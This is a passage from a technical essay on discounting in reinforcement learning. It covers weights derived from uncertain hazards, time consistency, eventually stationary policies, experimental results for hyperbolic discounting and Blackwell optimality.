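The weights 1/(1 + t) have an infinite sum, even though a task with any γ below 1 is certain to end. The expected number of steps for a given γ is 1/(1 − γ), and the average of 1/(1 − γ) under the uniform belief is infinite. Values of γ between 0 and 0.9 add ln 10, or about 2.3 steps, to this average. Values between 0.9 and 0.99 add the same amount, as do those between 0.99 and 0.999, and so on, because each range is a tenth as likely as the one before but its tasks last about ten times as long.

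Capping γ below 1 makes the expected task length finite, but the length depends on the cap. If γ is uniform between 0 and 0.99, the expected length is 4.7 steps, and raising the cap to 0.999 increases it to 6.9. The designer would therefore have to judge how small the hazard, the chance of ending at each step, can be, and only very long experience can test that judgment.

The Beta distributions offer a smoother remedy. Their density is proportional to γ^(a−1)(1 − γ)^(b−1), so b controls how much belief lies near 1. Kwiatkowski and colleagues use them to build what they call Beta-weighted discounting. Each weight follows from the one before:

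w_(t+1) = w_t × (a + t)/(a + b + t)

The weights add up to (a + b − 1)/(b − 1) if b is above 1 and to infinity otherwise. Their sum is the average of 1/(1 − γ), and this factor lowers the exponent of 1 − γ in the density from b − 1 to b − 2. The area under the resulting curve near γ = 1 is finite only if b is above 1. With b = 1 the weights are 1/(1 + t/a), the hyperbolic case. With a = 1 and b = 2 they are 2/((t + 1)(t + 2)), twice the weights summed above by cancelling terms.

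Being less certain about γ makes the expected task longer even if the average γ stays the same:

| Belief about γ | Average γ | Expected number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Beta(90, 10) | 0.9 | 11 |
| Beta(18, 2) | 0.9 | 19 |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.9 | infinite |

A designer who is unsure of the hazard and simply plugs in the average γ therefore gets an agent that is too short-sighted.

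### Which weights can an unknown hazard explain?

An unknown constant hazard always produces a positive mixture of geometric weights. Every such mixture is completely monotone, which means that the weights, their differences w_t − w_(t+1), the differences of those differences, and so on are never negative. This is because the m-th round of differences for γ^t is (1 − γ)^m γ^t, which is never negative, and an average of such terms is never negative either. As *Hausdorff moment sequences and hypergeometric functions* (2024) recounts, Hausdorff proved that, conversely, every completely monotone sequence that starts at 1 is the average of γ^t under some probability distribution over values of γ from 0 to 1. There is only one such distribution, so someone who knew all of an agent's weights could work out the belief about the hazard behind them.

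The first two rounds of the test already exclude many weightings. *Completely monotone sequences and harmonic mappings* (2021) notes that a completely monotone sequence never rises and is convex, so its drops never get larger. Full weight for 19 steps and none afterwards fails the test because the only drop follows steps with no drop. These weights are still survival probabilities, for a task known to last exactly 19 steps.

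Mixtures also have a hazard that never rises, because tasks with a high hazard tend to end early and those still running are increasingly the ones with a low hazard. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) gives the continuous-time version, in which a mixture of different exponential functions always shows strictly decreasing impatience.

But a hazard that never rises does not guarantee that the weights come from a mixture. The hyperbolic weights with their ratio capped at 10/11 are exactly geometric from step 10 on. A mixture's weights can become exactly geometric only if the mixture contains a single positive value of γ, and then they would be geometric from step 1 on, which the capped weights are not.

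### A task that ends at its second failure

The weights t times γ^t are not a mixture of this kind. They aren't survival probabilities either, even after multiplying by a constant, because they start at zero and then rise, and the probability that a task is still running cannot increase over time.

A related task does produce a term with t in it. Suppose a machine has one spare part. At each step a part fails with probability 1 − γ. The machine survives the first failure and stops at the second. It is still running at step t if there have been no failures, which has probability γ^t, or exactly one, which can have happened at any of t steps. Together,

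w_t = γ^t + t(1 − γ)γ^(t−1)

For γ = 0.9, the weights are 1 at steps 0 and 1, 0.99 at step 2, and 0.74 at step 10. The second term rises at first, but γ^t falls by at least as much, so the weights never increase. The expected length is 2/(1 − γ), or 20 steps. Geometric weights with γ = 0.95 have the same sum, but the machine's weights are larger from step 1 to step 24 and smaller after that.

For γ = 1/2, the formula reduces to (t + 1)γ^t, the milder version of t γ^t. For larger γ, (t + 1)γ^t rises at first, so it cannot be a survival probability.

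The machine's hazard rises with time, because it becomes more likely that the spare has already been used. No uncertainty about a constant hazard can produce this pattern. The table compares several endings, with γ = 0.9 for the machine:

| When the task ends | Hazard at step 0 | At step 9 | At step 99 | Mixture of geometric weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant hazard of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |
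| unknown γ, uniform | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.010 | yes |
| unknown γ, Beta(1, 2) | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.020 | yes |
| second failure | 0 | 0.05 | 0.092 | no |
| after exactly 19 steps | 0 | 0 | already over | no |

If the agent can see whether the spare is in use, the designer should put this fact into the state. Write V for the value of a state once the spare is in use and U for its value before that. For a fixed policy,

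U(s) = E[r + γ U(s′) + (1 − γ) V(s′)]

For a machine that earns 1 per step, V = 10 and U = 1 + 0.9U + 1, so U = 20, which is the sum of the weights. An agent that sees the failure can change its plans when it happens, so the weights w_t apply only to agents that cannot see it.

### What should an agent believe after surviving n steps?

An agent that is unsure of its hazard learns something by surviving. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, n steps of survival multiply the belief in each value of γ by γ^n, and the agent then rescales the beliefs so that they add up to 1. The probability of surviving another k steps becomes

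w_(n+k)/w_n

These weights are clock-anchored, so an agent that updates its belief about the hazard keeps its plan. The step number is evidence about the hazard, so the agent has a good reason to track it. The step number carries no information only when the hazard is known and constant.

In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 at step 365 and 1.1 at step 366, an agent with a uniform belief about γ plans at step 0 to wait for the 1.1. By step 365 it has survived 365 times, so it puts the probability of surviving one more step at 366/367. Waiting is therefore worth about 1.097, so the agent still waits. If it went back to its original belief, it would put that probability at 1/2 and take the 1.

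The updated belief can also change the best action. The clock-anchored weights 1/((t + 1)(t + 2)), which made an agent sell the potted tree at step 3 but plant it at step 10, are the survival probabilities for a Beta(1, 2) belief, up to a constant factor. An agent with this belief that has survived n steps expects n + 2 more, counting the current one, so planting is worth n + 1. The agent grows more patient with age because it has better evidence that it will last. Under the uniform belief, the expected remaining length stays infinite however long the agent has lasted, because b stays at 1.

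Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves in general that a decision-maker who updates by Bayes' rule and also has a pure preference for early rewards is time consistent if and only if that preference is exponential. This holds for any pattern in the risk of dying. In one of his examples, some promises are always kept and others never are. Suppose a person gives each kind a probability of 1/2 and also discounts each day of delay by a factor of 0.9. The weights are the quasi-hyperbolic ones from the discussion of future well-being, so this person too would rather have 3 units in eleven days than 2 in ten. If the promise still holds on day ten, the person knows it is the reliable kind, values the 3 units at 2.7 and waits.

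Halevy also allows the hazard to grow with age. Human mortality after childhood grows roughly as e^(bt), where b is here the rate of ageing, and each person has an unknown frailty that multiplies this factor. Suppose the belief about frailty is exponential with mean 0.1. If b is 0.05, the expected hazard falls from 0.1 at the start to 0.072 after ten units of time, because surviving that long is evidence of low frailty, which lowers the expected hazard more than ageing raises it. If b is 0.2, the expected hazard rises to 0.176 over the same period.

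Sozou's explanation of hyperbolic weights therefore does not explain why people abandon their plans. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate this with a taxpayer who decides in February to do seven hours of paperwork on 1 April rather than eight hours on 15 April, but puts it off when April comes. They argue that under Sozou's model the taxpayer should become more resolved to work on 1 April. Strictly, the resolve should stay the same, because updating divides the weights of both dates by the same number.

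Another possible explanation is that the reward may arrive early. A blackbird may wait by a bush with a large crop that should ripen late, or by one with a smaller crop due sooner. As days pass without fruit, an early crop becomes less likely, and this reduces the value of waiting for the large crop more than for the small one. A bird that started by waiting for the large crop may then do well to switch bushes, so its change of mind need not be a mistake.

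Fedus and colleagues draw one hazard at the start of each episode, or separate run of the task, and keep it until the end. But their agent measures its hyperbolic weights from the present in every state, which amounts to returning to its original belief about the hazard at every step. This is harmless if the agent makes a single decision at the start, but otherwise it can cause reversals. Assuming that the world draws a new hazard at every step would not justify the practice, because the probability of surviving t steps would then be the average γ raised to the power t, or (1/2)^t for the uniform belief, and the correct weights would be geometric. Hyperbolic weights require a hazard that persists, and the agent can learn about such a hazard.

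### Learning when the length of each episode is uncertain

Mandal and colleagues study how fast an agent can learn a task under such weights. The agent plays T episodes, each with a random length that is set in advance but unknown to the agent during play. For example, an episode could be a visit to a website, since users leave after varying times. They measure success by regret, the total reward the agent loses over the T episodes by not following the best policy from the beginning.

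The best policy must be chosen without knowing the episode lengths, since the learner isn't given them either. One of the paper's definitions picks the best policy for each length separately, which no learner can match. Suppose an episode lasts 1 step or 100 with equal probability. An agent told the length in advance would sell the potted tree in the short episodes and plant it in the long ones, for an average of 52. Without that information, the best it can do is always plant, for an average of 49.5. This problem doesn't affect the bounds below, which are for the weighted return.

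The algorithm first finds a step N beyond which little weight remains. It then keeps a separate table of action values for each step up to N and works backwards with the Bellman equation for clock-anchored weights. It explores by adding a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. N grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes T for geometric weights, but as T^(1/(2p−1)) for the weights (1 + t)^(−p). With p = 1.5, the algorithm therefore needs about a thousand tables for a million episodes, up to a constant factor.

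With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Mandal and colleagues prove that for large enough T the regret is at most of the order of

√(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 for geometric weights

√(SA) × T^(1/(2 − 1/p)) for the weights (1 + t)^(−p), with p ≥ 2

leaving out logarithmic factors. For p between 1 and 2 the second bound has an extra factor of (p − 1)^(−p/(p−1)), which is 8 for p = 1.5 and 100 billion for p = 1.1. Dividing by T gives the average loss per episode, which shrinks more slowly when the weights have a longer tail:

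| Weights | Bound on regret grows as | Episodes needed to cut the bound per episode to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| geometric | T^0.5 | 100 times as many |
| (1 + t)^(−2) | T^0.67 | 1,000 times as many |
| (1 + t)^(−1.5) | T^0.75 | 10,000 times as many |
| (1 + t)^(−1.1) | T^0.92 | a trillion times as many |

These are upper limits on how much this algorithm loses. The geometric bound matches the best possible bound known for a related setting without episodes, but Mandal and colleagues report no such match for the other weights. Part of the gap could therefore come from the proof method.

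If the agent doesn't know the distribution of lengths, it can estimate the survival probabilities from the episodes it has seen. This leaves the geometric bound unchanged, apart from logarithmic factors. For p ≥ 2 and many episodes, the exponent rises to (p + 1)/(2p), which is 0.75 instead of 0.67 for p = 2. (The paper's introduction prints p/(1 + 2p), but that would make ignorance of the distribution an advantage.)

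They also tested the algorithm on Taxi, a small grid world, over 100 episodes with 10 trials per setting. The baselines were versions of a standard algorithm that assumed a fixed episode length of 10, 20 or 30 steps. The new algorithm had lower regret than all of them when episode lengths were quasi-hyperbolic, or geometric with γ = 0.95 or 0.975. It only matched the best baseline when lengths were polynomial, or geometric with γ = 0.9. Episodes last 20 steps on average at γ = 0.95, but the baseline that assumed 20 steps still had higher regret, so using the right average length was not enough. The experiment did not test an agent with geometric weights on polynomial lengths, so it doesn't show how much an agent loses by using geometric weights where they are wrong.

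### Endings that depend on what the agent does

All of this assumes that the agent cannot influence when the task ends. In many tasks it can, such as when a robot runs too fast and falls over, or a reckless driver crashes. Mandal and colleagues note that when the task's length depends on the policy, minimising regret is no longer the same as minimising it under a fixed list of weights.

Suppose an agent can pick the planted tree gently, for 1 piece of fruit and a 5 per cent risk of killing it each time, or strip it for 2 pieces and a 20 per cent risk. Always picking gently yields 20 pieces on average before the tree dies, and always stripping yields 10. If the designer leaves the tree's death out of the model and sets γ = 0.9 to allow for it, gentle picking is valued at 10 and stripping at 20, so the agent wrongly chooses stripping. The risk belongs in the model, either as a transition to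 a dead tree or as a discount factor of 0.95 for gentle picking and 0.8 for stripping, which Pitis's axioms permit.

One can still defend a fixed hazard as an allowance for everything the model leaves out, such as the sale of the garden. Fedus and colleagues argue similarly that discounting makes a policy robust to risks absent from training. With an outside hazard of 1 − γ per step, gentle picking is worth 1/(1 − 0.95γ) and stripping is worth 2/(1 − 0.8γ). Gentle picking is better as long as the outside hazard is below 1/11. Above that, stripping the tree is better because the garden is likely to be sold before the agent benefits from picking gently.

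This defence works only if the outside risk is independent of what the agent does, and it makes γ a quantity to estimate. A constant risk supports geometric weights if its size is known, and a mixture of geometric weights if it isn't. The defence does not support the common practice of training simulated robots with γ = 0.99 and stopping every run at 1,000 steps. If γ = 0.99 represents a 1% chance of ending at each step, the average run should last 100 steps, but a robot that cannot end its run early is certain to reach step 999.

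## How are agents trained under other weightings, and what have the experiments found?

Many reinforcement learning methods train by repeating a simple update. To find the value of the planted tree with γ = 0.9, a program can start from any guess, such as V = 0, and keep replacing V with 1 + 0.9V. The guesses are 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44 and so on. The correct value is 10, so the errors are 10, 9, 8.1, 7.29 and 6.56, each 0.9 times the one before.

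The same thing happens in larger tasks. Suppose two tables of values differ by at most e in every state, and the program updates both with the Bellman equation. For any action, the immediate reward is the same for both. The value of the next state differs by at most e and is multiplied by γ. Choosing the best action can't widen the gap, so the new tables differ by at most γe.

An update is a contraction if it multiplies the difference between any two tables of values by at most a fixed factor below 1. Updating the correct table leaves it unchanged, so updating any other table moves it closer to the correct one. The error falls to a hundredth of its initial size in 44 updates for γ = 0.9 and in 459 for γ = 0.99. Geometric weights let a program find a best policy using one value per state, and that policy is stationary. Other weights that depend only on time require additional methods.

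### Adding the step number to the state

The general fix is to include the step number in the state, so that "planted tree at step 9" and "planted tree at step 10" are different states. The Bellman equation for clock-anchored weights then applies, with the one-step factor w_(n+1)/w_n in place of γ. If this factor stays below some fixed number smaller than 1, the update is still a contraction.

*Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) uses a slightly different construction for weights that fall at least as fast as some geometric sequence. Such weights can be written as β^t g(t), where β is below 1 and g(t) is bounded. The agent discounts geometrically with the factor β and multiplies the reward at step t by g(t). For example, if the weights are t × 0.9^t and β = 0.95, then g(t) is t × (0.9/0.95)^t, which stays below 7. Including the step number in the state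 makes this an ordinary geometrically discounted task, so some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the original state and the step number.

Power weights such as 1/(1 + t)² don't meet these conditions, because their one-step factor approaches 1. A program can still compute values, but no fixed number of updates is enough for every step. Covering 99 per cent of the remaining weight takes 61 steps from step 0 but about 9,850 from step 99.

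Moghimi and colleagues propose capping the one-step factor, which restores the contraction because the weights become geometric after some step. The cap also changes the task, but we can limit the resulting loss. With the weights 1/(1 + t)², for example, we could cap the factor at its value at step 9, which is (10/11)², or about 0.83. From step 9 onwards, the true weights add up to 0.105 and the capped ones to 0.058. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, capping changes any policy's return by at most the difference, 0.048. The best policy under the capped weights therefore falls short of the best return under the true weights by at most 0.048, or 3 per cent of the largest possible return.

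Moghimi and colleagues also study agents that dislike risk, whose best action can depend on the rewards they have already collected. They prove that such an agent loses little if it ignores risk once the weights have become geometric. For one standard measure of risk aversion, with coefficient a, the loss is at most

a × (range of rewards)² × (weight remaining at the switch)² / 8

In the example with a = 1, this is 0.0004, far less than the cap itself can cost.

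### When the best policy stops changing

An agent whose policy keeps changing with time needs an endless list of instructions. In 1994, Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz proved that a large class of weights doesn't require this. If a task has finitely many states and actions, and the weights are a sum of finitely many geometric weightings, some best policy is eventually stationary, meaning that it stops changing after some time step. Each geometric weighting can apply to its own reward. For example, fruit can have one discount factor and the cost of watering another.

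Carmon reviews the proof, which resembles the argument about t times γ^t. The discount factors are γ_1, γ_2 and so on, with γ_1 the largest.

1. In each state, find the actions that are best for the γ_1 part of the return alone. Let δ be the smallest loss in this part that any other action causes.
2. By step n, the γ_2 part has shrunk by (γ_2/γ_1)^n relative to the γ_1 part, and the later parts have shrunk even more. From some step N_1 on, the most that all these parts together could gain is less than δ. The agent then takes only actions that are best for γ_1.
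3. If this leaves one action per state, the policy is stationary from N_1 on. If not, all the remaining choices tie on the γ_1 part, so drop that part and repeat the argument with γ_2.
4. The process ends when one action per state remains or no discount factors are left. Any choice that still remains is a true tie. The program then works backwards to find the actions for the earlier steps.

The task must be finite because, with infinitely many states or actions, the losses in the first step could come arbitrarily close to zero.

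To apply the theorem to the fruit tree, suppose the weights are 0.1 × 0.9^t + 0.9 × 0.8^t and the agent gets the potted tree at step n. Selling is worth 0.5 × 0.9^n + 4.5 × 0.8^n, and planting is worth 0.9 × 0.9^n + 3.6 × 0.8^n. The agent sells up to step 6 and plants from step 7 on, as an agent with γ = 0.9 always would. The proof gives a larger bound, 33 steps, because it has to rule out every mistake, and the smallest one here, resting for a step in front of a planted tree, reduces the γ_1 part by only 0.1.

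A tie in the γ_1 part requires another round of the argument. Lowering γ_1 by a tiny amount would leave a single best action, but Carmon points out that this isn't worthwhile, because the loss δ would then be tiny too, making N_1 very large and adding many more steps to the program.

Carmon extends the theorem to sums of infinitely many geometric weightings, under two further conditions. The coefficients must make the sum converge absolutely from some step on, and no two stationary policies may have the same value under every discount factor. The second condition is needed to ensure that the process of dropping tied parts eventually reaches a discount factor without ties, because it means two policies can tie at only finitely many factors in the relevant range.

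One of Carmon's examples is the weighting

w_t = (e^(β^t) − 1)/(e − 1)

which is a sum of geometric weightings with the factors β, β², β³ and so on. With β = 0.9 the weights start at 1, 0.85 and 0.73. The one-step factor rises from 0.85 towards 0.9, so an early delay costs more than a later one, as with hyperbolic weights. But hyperbolic weights themselves fall outside the theorem. They fall more slowly than any geometric sequence, so a mixture that produces them must contain discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, and there is no largest factor below 1 to start from.

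### A policy that never settles

Even when the weights decrease at every step, there may be no best policy that is eventually stationary. Carmon shows this with the weights 0.45^t, doubled at steps 0, 6, 12 and so on. These weights still decrease at every step because 0.45 is less than one half.

The agent starts at home, where it can choose a short trip or a long one. The short trip brings a reward of 3 on departure and takes two steps. The long trip brings 4 and takes four steps.

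| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| always take the short trip | 6.79 |
| always take the long trip | 8.17 |
| alternate, with the long trip first | 8.19 |

The alternating agent is home at every step that is a multiple of 6, and each time it collects the reward of 4 at double weight. The agent that always takes the long trip gets home at steps 4, 8 and 12, so it misses the doubling at step 6. The agent that always takes the short trip is home for every doubling but earns only 3.

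No eventually stationary policy does as well as the alternating one. Once such a policy becomes stationary, the agent makes trips of only one length, so it soon arrives home at a time that is a multiple of 6. From then on, the task is the same as the original, except that all the weights are smaller by the same factor. The agent is following one of the two stationary policies, and both are worse than alternating.

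Always taking the long trip falls only 0.02 short of the best return, and alternating for 12 steps before switching to long trips falls only about a millionth short. For any summable weights and bounded rewards, an agent can get arbitrarily close to the best return by following the best policy for long enough and then any stationary policy. The counterexample therefore limits the guarantees of exact algorithms more than the returns a designer can achieve.

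### Learning with several discount factors at once

In large tasks, a neural network replaces the table of values. It can take the step number as an input, so one network can cover every step. Hyperbolic weights are mixtures of geometric ones, so Fedus and colleagues trained a network to learn the value of each action for several discount factors at once. The agent then adds up these values, weighting each by its discount factor's share of the mixture.

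The sum is correct only if all the values belong to the same policy. For example, suppose the discount factors 0.5 and 0.9 each have a share of one half. The best choice is to sell the potted tree for 5 if γ = 0.5 and to plant it, for a value of 9, if γ = 0.9. These values average 7, but no policy achieves that, because selling and planting are both worth 5 under the mixture. In the version by Moghimi and colleagues, the agent therefore uses the combined value to pick one next action and updates the predictions for all the factors with that action.

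Fedus and colleagues keep the shares fixed, so their agent starts again from w_0 at every step and may abandon its plans. Moghimi and colleagues make the shares change with time. If p_i is the share of γ_i at the start, its share at step t is

p_i γ_i^t / (p_1 γ_1^t + p_2 γ_2^t + ... + p_m γ_m^t)

If the discount factors 0.5 and 0.9 start with equal shares, the share of 0.9 is 64 per cent at step 1 and 99.7 per cent at step 10. Calculating these shares is the same as updating a belief about the hazard after surviving t steps, and it makes the weights clock-anchored. The mixture contains finitely many factors, so the Feinberg–Shwartz theorem applies. In a finite task, the agent eventually acts as if it had only the largest factor, except where actions are tied under that factor.

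Replacing a continuous mixture with a few discount factors introduces an error. Moghimi and colleagues tested its effect in a grid where an agent commits to one of six targets that differ in delay and risk. They used the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t) and three attitudes to risk. Three factors led to the correct target in one of the three cases, six in two and ten in all three. In the same grid, the effect of switching from γ = 0.8 to the hyperbolic weights depended on the agent's attitude to risk. An agent indifferent to risk chose a nearer target, while both risk-averse agents chose a more distant one.

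### What the Atari results can separate

The largest test of these methods used Atari video games, a standard benchmark. Moghimi and colleagues trained agents on 50 of them, leaving out some that are especially hard to explore, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Each agent played 40 million frames of each game, a fifth of the usual amount, with 3 random seeds. The agents used QR-DQN, which predicts the distribution of the return instead of only its average, and approximated the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + 0.05t) with ten discount factors.

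The table shows how often the first agent in each pair beat the second. "Consistent" means the shares change with time, and "fixed shares" refers to the method of Fedus and colleagues. The "largest factor" agent learns values for all ten factors but acts only on the values for the largest factor.

| Comparison | Games won out of 50 | Median improvement | Differences between the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
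| consistent vs fixed shares | 39 | 18.1% | step number as input, weights after step 0 |
| consistent vs fixed shares with step number | 33 | 8.0% | weights after step 0 |
| consistent vs largest factor | 36 | 17.0% | step number as input, shape, reach |
| consistent vs γ = 0.99 | 40 | 51.3% | step number as input, extra predictions, shape, reach |
| largest factor vs γ = 0.99 | 30 | 9.6% | extra predictions, reach |

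Comparing the top two rows suggests that part of the improvement came from seeing the step number. When the agent with fixed shares also sees it, the median improvement drops from 18 to 8 per cent. The remaining advantage is probably not just luck, because if each game were a coin toss, an agent would win 33 or more out of 50 only about once in 60 tries.

Moghimi and colleagues attribute this advantage to time consistency, but the consistent agent also gives more weight to distant reward. Their settings put the largest of the ten discount factors at about 0.9985, and the mixture has a mean delay of roughly 230 steps at step 0. The mean delay stays the same for the agent with fixed shares, but for the consistent agent it grows to about 350 steps at step 100 and 560 at step 1,000, because the larger factors make up a growing share of the mixture. That change alone might well raise the consistent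 agent's score in a long game.

The agent that acts on the largest factor offers some evidence against this explanation. From the start, its mean delay is about 670 steps, yet the consistent agent beats it in 36 games. But the largest-factor agent doesn't see the step number, and seeing it seems to help. Testing an agent that acts on a single factor and also sees the step number would settle the matter, but the experiment doesn't include one.

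The scores also limit what we can conclude. They are totals of clipped rewards, apparently undiscounted, so they don't measure how much hyperbolically discounted reward each agent earns by its own weighting. In theory, a perfectly trained consistent agent does best on that measure when it is calculated from step 0, but it won't necessarily score more points.

Fedus and colleagues reported that learning values over several horizons often improves a strong agent, even without hyperbolic discounting. The usual explanation is that predicting more things makes the network learn a better description of the game. The bottom row of the table fits this finding but doesn't isolate the effect of the extra predictions, because the two agents also differ in mean delay, at about 670 and 99 steps. Thirty wins would also occur by chance about one time in ten.

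The agents in the top three rows all learn values for the same ten factors, so extra predictions can't explain the consistent agent's advantage there. They could explain part of its much larger advantage over the agent with γ = 0.99. None of the five comparisons changes the shape of the weights while holding reach fixed, so the experiment can't show that hyperbolic weights are better than a well-chosen γ. Learning ten sets of values instead of one added less than 5 per cent to the running time.

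### A task with two paydays

In a smaller experiment by Moghimi and colleagues, an agent starts with a wealth of 100 and invests it in one of 15 portfolios in each period. Halfway through, it can buy a goal that costs 100 and brings a reward of 1,000. At the end, it can buy one that costs 150 and brings a reward of 2,000. The researchers trained each agent three times and tested it over 10,000 simulated lives. With 30 periods, agents indifferent to risk behaved as follows.

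| Weights | Probability of buying the early goal | Probability of buying the late goal |
|---|---|---|
| equal weights | 23% | 74% |
| γ = 0.99 | 28% | 70% |
| 1/(1 + 0.05t) | 44% | 59% |

A geometric agent with a lower γ could match the hyperbolic agent's impatience in this experiment, although Moghimi and colleagues conclude that geometric discounting can't reproduce it. The agent can receive rewards only in periods 15 and 30, so its choices depend only on the ratio of the weights at those times. The later weight is 0.7 times the earlier one under hyperbolic discounting and 0.86 times under geometric discounting with γ = 0.99. With γ = 0.976, the geometric ratio would also be 0.7, so the best policy would be the same.

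The table therefore shows an effect of reach. The shape of the weighting can matter only when we compare tasks of different lengths. In a 10-period version of the task, the hyperbolic ratio is 0.83, which corresponds to γ = 0.964. No single γ therefore matches the hyperbolic agent in both versions.

### Advantage estimation for general weights

Algorithms such as PPO learn from advantages. An action's advantage is the difference between the return it leads to and the average return from that state. The agent can estimate the advantage by adding up all the rewards until the end of the run (Monte Carlo estimation), which is correct on average but noisy. It can also add up only the first few rewards and use the critic, the network that estimates values, to estimate the rest. This is less noisy but includes the critic's errors.

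Generalised advantage estimation, the standard method, averages over every possible number of real rewards, with a parameter λ that controls how quickly the longer estimates lose influence. Its usual form requires geometric weights. Kwiatkowski and colleagues rewrote it for arbitrary weights and called the result UGAE. Counting from the present step, the estimate with k real rewards is

w_0 r_0 + ... + w_(k−1) r_(k−1) + w_k V(s_k) − V(s_0)

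The V(s_k) term causes the error, because the critic's weights start again from w_0 at s_k. This formula therefore gives a reward j steps after s_k the weight w_k w_j instead of w_(k+j), and the two are equal only for geometric weights. For the planted tree and the weights 1/(1 + t)², V is 1.64. One real reward plus the critic's weighted value gives 1 + 0.25 × 1.64 = 1.41, so picking the fruit has an estimated advantage of −0.23. Its true advantage is 0, because the agent always picks the fruit. With these weights, the error undervalues rewards that arrive late.

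Kwiatkowski and colleagues prove that this error stays finite if the weights have a finite sum. Setting λ to 1 removes the error but turns the method back into Monte Carlo estimation. The method's computing time grows with the square of the length of a run. The researchers found the extra time negligible up to about 1,000 steps and noticeable at 10,000. Cutting off the weights after a fixed number of steps would reduce it for such long runs.

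UGAE was tested with PPO and Beta-weighted discounting on two simulated robots and two simulated crowds of 50 agents. Each result is an average over 8 runs.

| Task | Reward with UGAE | Reward with Monte Carlo estimation |
|---|---|---|
| balancing a double pendulum | 8,213 ± 1,067 | 3,364 ± 1,078 |
| a humanoid standing up | 137,300 ± 3,400 | 129,000 ± 2,520 |
| a crowd in a corridor | 11.2 ± 1.5 | −0.2 ± 2.7 |
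| crowds crossing | −1.5 ± 1.5 | −35.2 ± 8.8 |

UGAE did better in all four tasks, so its lower noise outweighed the error in the critic's values. Kwiatkowski and colleagues chose tasks where the standard method was already known to help under geometric weights, so an improvement was more likely than in an arbitrary task. Both columns use the same weights, so the results compare ways of estimating advantages and don't show whether Beta-weighted discounting is better than geometric discounting. The agents measure delays from the present, so they can be inconsistent in the same way as Fedus and colleagues' agent.

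### Training without a Bellman equation

If the weights depend only on delay and aren't geometric, an agent has to look for an equilibrium with its later selves to act consistently. Ko and Huh do this without learning a value function. Their method, Pontryagin-guided direct policy optimisation (PG-DPO), builds on a principle that Lev Pontryagin developed for optimal control.

The central quantity is the costate, the rate at which the return rises as the current state increases. An agent that knows the costate can choose an action by weighing the immediate reward against the effect on the state. Suppose a saver gets a reward of log c from spending c, and each unit of wealth left over adds 0.02 to the return. The saver should maximise log c − 0.02c, which means spending 50. Discounting affects this choice only through the costate.

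PG-DPO has two stages. In the first, a neural network that takes the state and time as input learns a rough policy. The program simulates many runs, calculates how the weighted return would change with each of the network's parameters, and adjusts them. In the second, the program simulates many runs under the rough policy from the state and time for which it needs an action, measuring the weights from that moment. It estimates the costate by averaging the effect of a small change in the starting state on the weighted return, then solves for the best action.

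Because every decision uses weights measured from its own moment, the method can be applied to any of the kinds of weights that Ko and Huh distinguish. They tested it on three tasks whose correct policies they could calculate by other means:

- steering towards a target under clock-anchored survival weights, (β/(β + t))^α, where the correct policy is the optimal one
- dividing wealth between spending and investments under hyperbolic weights that depend on delay, where it is the equilibrium
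- using up an uncertain resource under hyperbolic weights whose k changes with time, where it is again the equilibrium

The table gives the average distance from the correct policy. "Equation solvers" are neural networks trained to satisfy the equations that describe the solution. Their column shows the better of two. The results are for β = 0.2 in the first task, spending in the second and a linear change of k in the third.

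| Task | PG-DPO | First stage alone | Equation solvers | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| target | 0.015 | 0.038 | 0.195 | 0.251 |
| wealth | 0.003 | 0.232 | 0.064 | 0.466 |
| resource | 0.006 | 0.115 | 0.264 | 0.268 |

The first two rows are averages over 10 seeds. PG-DPO came closest in every case, but the comparison with PPO is uneven. PPO learns only from trial and error, whereas PG-DPO can calculate how a small change in the state or the policy would affect the simulated outcome. The first stage is a fairer baseline because it has the same access to the simulator. Adding the second stage cut the error by a factor of 2.6 in the first task, 67 in the second and 18 in the third. Part of the gap in the last two tasks may arise because the first stage maximises the return from its starting points and doesn't look for an equilibrium.

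The method needs a known last step and a simulator or learned model that lets the program calculate these effects, so it is better suited to problems in finance and engineering than to a robot that has to learn from experience alone. The errors measure how closely each method reproduces a known policy under given weights, so a designer can't use them to decide whether to choose those weights.

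## Does the shape of the weights matter to a very patient agent?

A policy's average reward is the limit, as T grows, of the sum of its first T rewards divided by T. Selling the potted tree brings 5 once and nothing afterwards, so its average reward is 0. Planting the tree and always picking has an average reward of 1. This comparison uses no weights, so their shape could not matter to an agent that cared only about average reward. Very patient agents come close to this in tasks with finitely many states, but in other tasks the shape can still matter.

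### What the average overlooks

An agent that rests for a thousand steps before picking its first fruit also has an average reward of 1. Hutter notes that no finite stretch of early rewards affects the average. In a task that ends, every reward belongs to such a stretch. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that if a designer models the end as a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, every policy has an average of 0. A chess program that always wins then has the same average as one that always loses.

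Blackwell's 1962 paper led to a finer criterion, Blackwell optimality. A policy meets it if it is best under γ^t for every γ from some threshold up to 1. In a task with finitely many states and actions, such a policy always exists. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) recount the reason in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. The value of a stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the values of two policies are either the same for every γ or equal at only finitely many. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so their ranking stops changing once γ passes the last point where two of their values cross. For the fruit tree, that point is 5/6.

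A Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the average reward. To see why, split the value of a policy into three parts:

V = g/(1 − γ) + h + (a remainder that shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1)

Here g is the average reward per step, and h, called the bias, is the total reward the policy earns above or below g per step. As γ approaches 1, the first part outgrows the others, so the policy with the highest g is best. If two policies tie on g, the one with the higher bias is better. Always picking the planted tree gives g = 1 and h = 0. Resting for a thousand steps first leaves g at 1 but lowers h to −1,000.

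Policies can tie on bias as well. If no reward follows, a reward of 2 now and a reward of 1 now plus 1 at the next step both have g = 0 and h = 2. Getting 2 now is still better for every γ below 1, so a Blackwell-optimal policy chooses it.

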